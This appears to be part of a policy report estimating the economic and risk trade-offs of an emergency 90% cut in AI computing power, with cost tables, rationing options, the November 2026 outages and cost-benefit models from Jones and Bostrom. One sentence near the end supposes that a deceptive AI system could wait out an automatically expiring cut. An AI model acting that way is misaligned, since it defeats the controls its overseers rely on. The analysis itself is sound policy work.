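AI chips also rank search results, choose advertisements and recommend videos. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX had combined sales of $645 billion in the third quarter. If worse search and recommendations reduced sales by 2–5% from that rate for a year, the companies would lose $50–130 billion in sales, though advertisers would spend some of that money elsewhere. The estimate leaves out scientific research and weather forecasting because they use few of the world's AI chips and bring in little money, but an interrupted drug study or a missed storm warning could still do a lot of harm.

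| Loss over one year | Basis | Starting figures from | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle research and training hardware | A quarter of $125–370 billion | Fitzgerald, Epoch AI | 30–90 |
| Sales of AI services | 90% of $100–250 billion | *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* | 90–225 |
| Canceled investment | 20–50% of $1 trillion | Fitzgerald, *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* | 200–500 |
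| Disruption to customers | Half to twice the lost sales | Assumption | 45–450 |
| Search, recommendation and advertising | 2–5% of seven companies' sales | LaC News24 | 50–130 |
| Total | | | 415–1,395 |

Canceled investment is the largest or second-largest cost, even though it doesn't involve switching off any chips. Supporters of the hardwired pause therefore expect it to do much less damage, because it would keep factories busy making inference-only chips.

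### Rationing the remaining tenth

The table assumes that every use of AI shrinks by 90%. The loss would be smaller if the remaining chips went to the most valuable uses. Suppose the most valuable tenth of computing provides this share of the total value:

0.1^a

If all uses are equally valuable, a is 1 and the share is 10%. If a is 0.5, the share is 32%, and if a is 0.3, it is 50%. Nobody knows the value of a, but some uses of AI are clearly worth far more per chip than others. If governments could save half the value, the losses in sales, disruption and other uses would fall by 44%. The total cost would fall only to about $0.3–1.0 trillion, because rationing would not reduce the losses from canceled investment or idle research chips.

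| Method | Who gets the chips | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cut for every owner | Each owner's most profitable users | A hospital's provider loses as much as a video app |
| Auction | Whoever pays most | Rich companies outbid hospitals and universities |
| Tradable permits | Whoever pays most, but the original owners keep the money | The same, and the largest owners profit from the shortage |
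| Official priority list | Uses that officials choose | Slow to draw up, open to lobbying, hard to check |

An equal cut is the easiest to arrange in an emergency, because inspectors only need to count chips. Trading could begin a few weeks later. If customers' total spending on compute stayed the same, the price of the remaining compute would rise tenfold, and many small companies would be unable to afford any.

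Another problem with an auction in an AI emergency is that the highest bidder might be a developer that wants to automate its own research, since a breakthrough would be worth more to it than a year of ordinary sales. Governments would have to exclude bids for such work. A workable compromise would be to reserve a small part of the remaining chips for hospitals, cyber defense and safety research, and sell the rest for inference on approved models. Inspectors would then have to check how buyers used the chips.

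### Cyber defense and the outages of November 2026

Companies increasingly use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do. A cut would take away much of this defense, but it would also affect attackers. The FBI warned in November 2026 that criminals and state-backed hackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source system that automates break-ins, since at least August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Google reported that attackers now use AI to examine software updates, identify the flaw each update fixes and build an attack on machines that haven't installed it.

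A cut could hurt cyber defenders more than attackers. A criminal group can run an open-source AI system on a few stolen or hidden chips, while a bank would obey the cut. Defenders also have to protect every machine, because an attacker needs only one way in. But everyone, including attackers, would find new software flaws more slowly. Which side lost more would depend mainly on how much of the remaining computing power went to defense.

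A series of failures in the same month made these questions urgent. These are the main ones, with the causes that the operators gave:

| Date | System | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft email and office services | A bug dating from July, rerouted traffic and too few servers |
| November 13 | US air traffic control | A new router that overloaded an old network |
| November 13–14 | Workday personnel software | A test of its disaster recovery site |
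| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | The National Security Agency's classified network | Routine maintenance |

The air traffic failure stopped US departures for almost five hours. *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (UA.News, 2026) puts the Federal Aviation Administration's count at about 12,500 canceled flights that day, though other reports range from 2,000 to 18,000. *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (Protos, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put the cost in the billions of dollars. A compute cut that accidentally stopped a few systems like air traffic control could quickly add tens of billions of dollars to the cost.

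No public evidence shows that an attack or a rogue AI system caused any of the failures. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said US intelligence agencies had found "zero evidence" of hostile involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. Microsoft ruled out an attack and AI involvement in its own failure. But most of these explanations come from the organizations that failed, and four days after the flights stopped, Duffy said the root cause was still unclear. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford University, told the Los Angeles Times that a common cause seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

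AI may have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia argued that AI finds so many flaws that organizations have to repair them all at once, which strains old systems. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Guardian, also names rushed repairs as an underlying cause. This explanation is plausible in general but fits the two largest failures poorly, because Microsoft's bug had been in its software for months and the air traffic failure began with new equipment. If Warner is right, a cut might make such accidents less common for a while.

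### Military uses and the balance of power

Armed forces use AI to analyze intelligence, plan operations and defend their networks. A cut that included the military would weaken all three, while the small chips inside drones and missiles would keep working. But Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a national security exemption could move AI work from civilian companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight.

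If every country cuts its computing power by 90%, each keeps its share of the world total. Using Epoch AI's country shares and a stock of 55 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have about 4.3 million left and China about 600,000. The American lead would still be about seven to one. The United States could still run several large projects at once, but China would have only as much computing power as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, too little to run many. China might therefore see an equal cut as unfair.

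Hidden chips could reverse this. If smugglers have brought a million H100s into China, the top of Scher and colleagues' range, China would have more undeclared chips than declared ones it was allowed to keep running. William Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. If he is right, the balance after a cut would depend even more on how much China could hide.

The economic losses would also be uneven. The United States has most of the chips and the investment, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands depend on selling chips or the machines that make them. Countries with little AI would lose access to rented computing but narrow the gap with richer rivals. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, worries that restraint could unwisely give authoritarian states an advantage, and that an international system of control would concentrate power.

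He also argues that a government may accept a cut without expecting to gain from it. In his example, a country that rushes to build superintelligence while its rival holds back faces a 50% risk of human extinction, compared with 10% if both hold back. Let dominance be worth 1 to the country and a world shared with its rival be worth s. Holding back is the better choice if:

0.9 × s > 0.5 × 1, so s > 0.56

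The country would need to value a shared world at a little over half of what it would gain from dominating everyone. A government that thinks the extinction risk is 1% would need to value a shared world much more highly, so agreement about the danger matters more than the exact division of chips.

### How much risk a cut would have to remove

Whether a cut is worth making depends on how much danger it removes. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than US output per person of $85,000 a year. For comparison, the Covid-19 pandemic carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

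Jones doesn't discuss a compute cut, but his reasoning applies to one. A life is worth about 118 years of output per person. If the same ratio holds in other countries, a cut pays for itself when:

reduction in extinction risk > cost as a share of yearly output ÷ 118

| Cost of the cut | Share of world output | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 trillion | 0.35% | 1 in 34,000 |
| $1.4 trillion | 1.2% | 1 in 10,000 |
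| $4.8 trillion, with a deep recession | 4% | 1 in 3,000 |

Even the highest figure is far below the risks that many AI researchers estimate. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, which Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The calculation counts only people alive today, and placing any value on future generations would lower the required reduction further.

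Jones also models how much a country should spend each year for a decade to reduce AI risk. The main result is 15.8% of output a year, and the average over 10 million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1%. These figures look too high by his own reasoning, so the simpler calculation is a safer guide. Spending 15.8% for ten years costs 158% of one year's output. In the model, that spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth only about 39% of one year's output.

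The simulations still show why effectiveness matters. In a third of them, the best amount to spend is nothing, because the risk is very low or spending hardly reduces it. A cut would likewise be worth its cost only if it reduced the risk enough. A year's delay might not reduce it at all if researchers don't use the time to make AI safer, or if the delay ends in a sudden rush to catch up.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. They find that even if the risk is about 1%, the low end of expert estimates, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. The 10% figure is for eliminating the risk entirely, which no cut in computing power can guarantee.

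### People who die during a delay

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and aging, delaying it by a year would lead to the deaths of some 62 million people who might otherwise have been saved. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation.

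In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

This compares launching now with never launching, so it is little help in judging a cut of one or two years. His models of timing are more relevant. They assume that 2.5% of all people die each year before superintelligence arrives. If the initial risk is 20%, a one-year delay must then reduce it by at least two percentage points to be worthwhile.

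But 62 million deaths are only about 0.75% of the world's population. The higher rate exaggerates the deaths from a short delay, because in a population with an average of 40 years left, most people won't die next year. The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile at each rate.

| Risk without the delay | With Bostrom's death rate | With the actual death rate |
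|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | 0.7 points |
| 5% | 2.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

At the actual rate, the cut has to reduce risk by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. That is about 50 to 170 times the reduction needed to justify the economic cost alone, excluding a deep recession. Bostrom's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a cut than its economic cost, provided that superintelligence would end most deaths soon after it arrived. If it raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, a possibility he also considers, the extra year of safety would be worth more than the lives lost, so the delay would be worthwhile even if it removed no risk.

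Many people would also reject the gamble that comes out best in the model. Bostrom accepts that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and his later models allow for this. He leaves out future generations on purpose. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't necessarily endorse this view, all things considered.

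His conclusions also count less against a cut than the 97% figure suggests. When the risk falls quickly at first, the best plan in many of his examples is to develop superintelligence fast and then pause for a few months to a few years before using it widely. Researchers would make the fastest progress on safety during the pause, because they could study the real system. A one-year emergency cut would fit his models well if it came at that point, rather than years earlier, and left safety researchers enough chips to do the work.

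### The cost of a false alarm

Governments would have to decide on a cut before they knew whether the danger was real. Suppose that a real emergency carries a 10% risk of extinction and that a cut would remove half of it, or five percentage points. The share of alarms that must be real for a cut to be worthwhile is then:

reduction needed ÷ 5 points

At the upper end of the ordinary cost estimate, a cut would have to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points to be justified, which means at least one alarm in 500 would have to be real. With a deep recession, the threshold would be about one in 150. If a year's delay also caused the deaths that Bostrom describes, it would be one in ten. Policymakers who disagree about what AI could do for medicine could therefore reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same uncertain evidence.

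The November outages show how such an alarm could arise. Six important systems failed within a week, AI-driven attacks were in the news, and rumors of a worldwide cyberattack spread online. People in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies. A government that already had the means to cut AI computing power quickly might well have considered doing so, though from everything known since, a cut would have been a mistake.

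A mistaken cut that officials noticed and ended within a week would cost about $8–27 billion, at the same weekly rate as a full-year cut. Companies would hardly have begun to cancel investment by then, but the disruption to customers would be greatest in the first days. Rules that ended a cut automatically unless officials renewed it would limit the damage, but a deceptive AI system could wait for the cut to expire.

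The loss of trust could cost more than the money. Bostrom warns that people who see a pause as pointless will be less willing to accept one when it matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a real emergency later, and that a false alarm makes governments 20 percentage points less likely to act on it. The added risk of extinction is:

0.10 × 0.20 × 5 points = 0.1 points

That is ten times the reduction needed to justify the ordinary cost. A one-week false alarm could do almost as much of this harm as a year-long one. This is a reason to try narrower measures first when there is time, such as stopping one developer or one model, and to publish the evidence for a cut as soon as possible.
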